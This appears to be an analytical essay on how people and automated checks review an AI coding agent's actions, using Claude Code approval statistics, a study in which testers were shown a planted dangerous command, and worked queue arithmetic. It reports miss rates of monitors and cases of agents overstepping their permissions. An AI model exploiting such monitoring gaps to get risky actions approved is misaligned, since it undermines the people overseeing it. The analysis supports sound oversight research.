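Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed for their approval.

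Users also change how they review as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

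That is one possibility, but an agent that doesn't stop for permission also leaves more work to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. And many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude sorted these reasons into categories, so the shares are approximate.

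An approval rate of 97% sounds careless, but it can't show how good the reviewers are. If e is the share of actions that are wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound actions that the reviewer stops by mistake, then

share of actions stopped = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different reviewers can have the same approval rate. In these invented examples, each reviewer sees 10,000 actions and approves 97% of them.

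| Reviewer | Wrong actions | Wrong actions caught | Sound actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no mistakes | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Attentive | 100 | 90 | 210 |
| Stops 3% at random | 100 | 3 | 297 |

The high rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything, but a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach.

Measuring how many errors people catch requires knowing which actions are wrong. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who worked with Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, one permission request was replaced with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace these requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

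These results fit the idea that people stop reading when nearly every request is harmless. However, the testers had none of their own work at risk, so real users might be more careful. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue doesn't explain the whole drop. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but he would like more independent confirmation of the company's wider safety claims.

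### A queue of 10,000 actions

Even a much better reviewer can do more harm than good when errors are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly stops 5% of the sound actions will make 80 good overrides and 495 bad ones. By the break-even condition given earlier, the review is worthwhile only if correcting an error does more than about 6.2 times (495 ÷ 80) as much good as a false stop does harm.

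Suppose a risk score picks out the 1,000 riskiest actions, which contain 60 of the errors, and the reviewer sees only those. The last column shows what she would achieve if she also checked the rest.

| | All 10,000 actions | Riskiest 1,000 | Other 9,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Sound actions stopped | 495 | 47 | 448 |
| False stops per error caught | 6.2 | 1.0 | 14 |

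With the shorter queue, a correction needs to do only about as much good as a false stop does harm. But 40 errors take effect without review. The reviewer misses another 12, so 52 errors get through, compared with 20 if she checks everything.

Checking the other 9,000 actions catches 32 more errors but causes 448 more false stops, so it is worthwhile only if a correction is worth more than avoiding 14 false stops. If a correction is worth 10, the short queue yields a net gain equivalent to avoiding 433 false stops, compared with 305 for the full queue. If a correction is worth 20, the full queue yields the larger gain, 1,105 compared with 913. Because that advantage of 192 is spread over 9,000 extra actions, it would disappear if the burden of reading an action were more than about 2% of the burden of a false stop.

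In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked. The errors that a good filter misses may therefore be hard for people to catch too. The example assumes that the reviewer is equally good at finding errors in both parts of the queue, so searching the other 9,000 could produce well over 14 false stops per error found.

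The assumption that the reviewer catches 80% of errors is also generous. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, and the false-stop rate stayed at 5%, review would be worthwhile only if the benefit of one correction outweighed the harm of about 36 false stops in the full queue, or 6 in the short one.

Besides risk, a company could sensibly consider how easily an error can be undone when choosing what a person reviews. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers appeared irreversible. A company could send all of those to a reviewer, however low their risk scores. It could also use learned deferral to choose the cases. There is little evidence on assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this. On average, the combinations did slightly better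 than the better of the two alone, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out that they did worse.

### Ways to improve review

Researchers have tested few of the usual remedies on people who review automated actions. The table separates what they have tested from what can only be inferred from other settings.

| Measure | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Judging the case before seeing the system's answer | Tested in laboratory experiments |
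| A second look at every stop | Tested on an automated check, inferred for people |
| Feedback on outcomes | Compared between studies, not randomised |
| Recorded reasons | Inferred from job centres and child protection |
| Audits of random unescalated cases | Inferred from sampling theory and tax audits |
| Authority based on measured skill | Inferred from bail courts and radiology |

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in a simulation. Participants received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own view. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. This supports asking reviewers for their own view before they see the system's advice. But the Colorado teams that did better with a child protection score saw it before they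 deliberated, so the best order may depend on how good the advice is. Nobody could form an independent view of 10,000 commands, so this approach suits a short queue of important decisions.

Re-examining every stop can remove many false ones, and it is feasible because there are far fewer stops than actions. Anthropic's automated check has a second stage that re-examines whatever the first blocks. In an earlier evaluation, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of sound actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With the second stage, the check blocked 0.4% of sound actions and missed 17% of real cases. In the queue of 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would catch 93 errors with about 840 false stops, and the two together would catch 83 with about 40. An agency could do something similar by having reviewers escalate their stops to a senior colleague. However,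 the rate of missed cases is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples, and a tired senior colleague might approve stops too readily, as tired reviewers do with actions.

Feedback may be the most promising measure, but public agencies would find it hard to provide. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from accurate, quick feedback and badly when it is noisy or late. A programmer may find out within minutes that a command deleted the wrong file. A job centre waits months to see whether someone found work, and a bail court gets no feedback on the people it detains. An agency could give reviewers faster feedback by having experts re-examine a sample of their decisions, but the reviewers would then learn to agree with the experts, who can also be wrong.

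Recorded reasons are useful for improving the rule, as the Swedish caseworkers' notes showed. Every caseworker in that study had to record reasons, so it can't show whether doing so leads to better decisions. If reviewers have to justify only their overrides, approval becomes the easier choice. An agency could avoid this by also asking reviewers to justify a small random sample of their approvals.

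Random audits are the only one of these measures that would reveal the 40 errors outside the short queue, but they need to be large. An auditor who checks 300 of the 9,000 unreviewed actions will find 1.3 errors on average, even if she recognises every error she sees, and she has about a one in four chance of finding none. A clean audit of that size is weak evidence that the filter works. After ten such queues, she would have checked 3,000 actions and could expect to find about 13 errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many the filter misses. The randomly chosen desk audits in Senegal offer the same kind of check. These calculations don't show whether reviewers become more careful when they know about audits.

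Giving better reviewers more authority makes sense if their skill lasts, as it partly did among the mid-Atlantic bail judges. But people who review rare errors may be as hard to grade individually as those judges were. A reviewer who checks 500 actions a week from the full queue sees about 20 errors in four weeks. If her true catch rate is 80%, the rate measured from those errors has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Planting 100 known errors in her queue would cut this to 4 points; Anthropic's study planted one per tester. The agency would also have to count how many sound actions she stops, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by stopping everything. A cap on stops would discourage this, but under the model of limited overrides, a good reviewer would then let some minor errors through to save her stops for worse ones.
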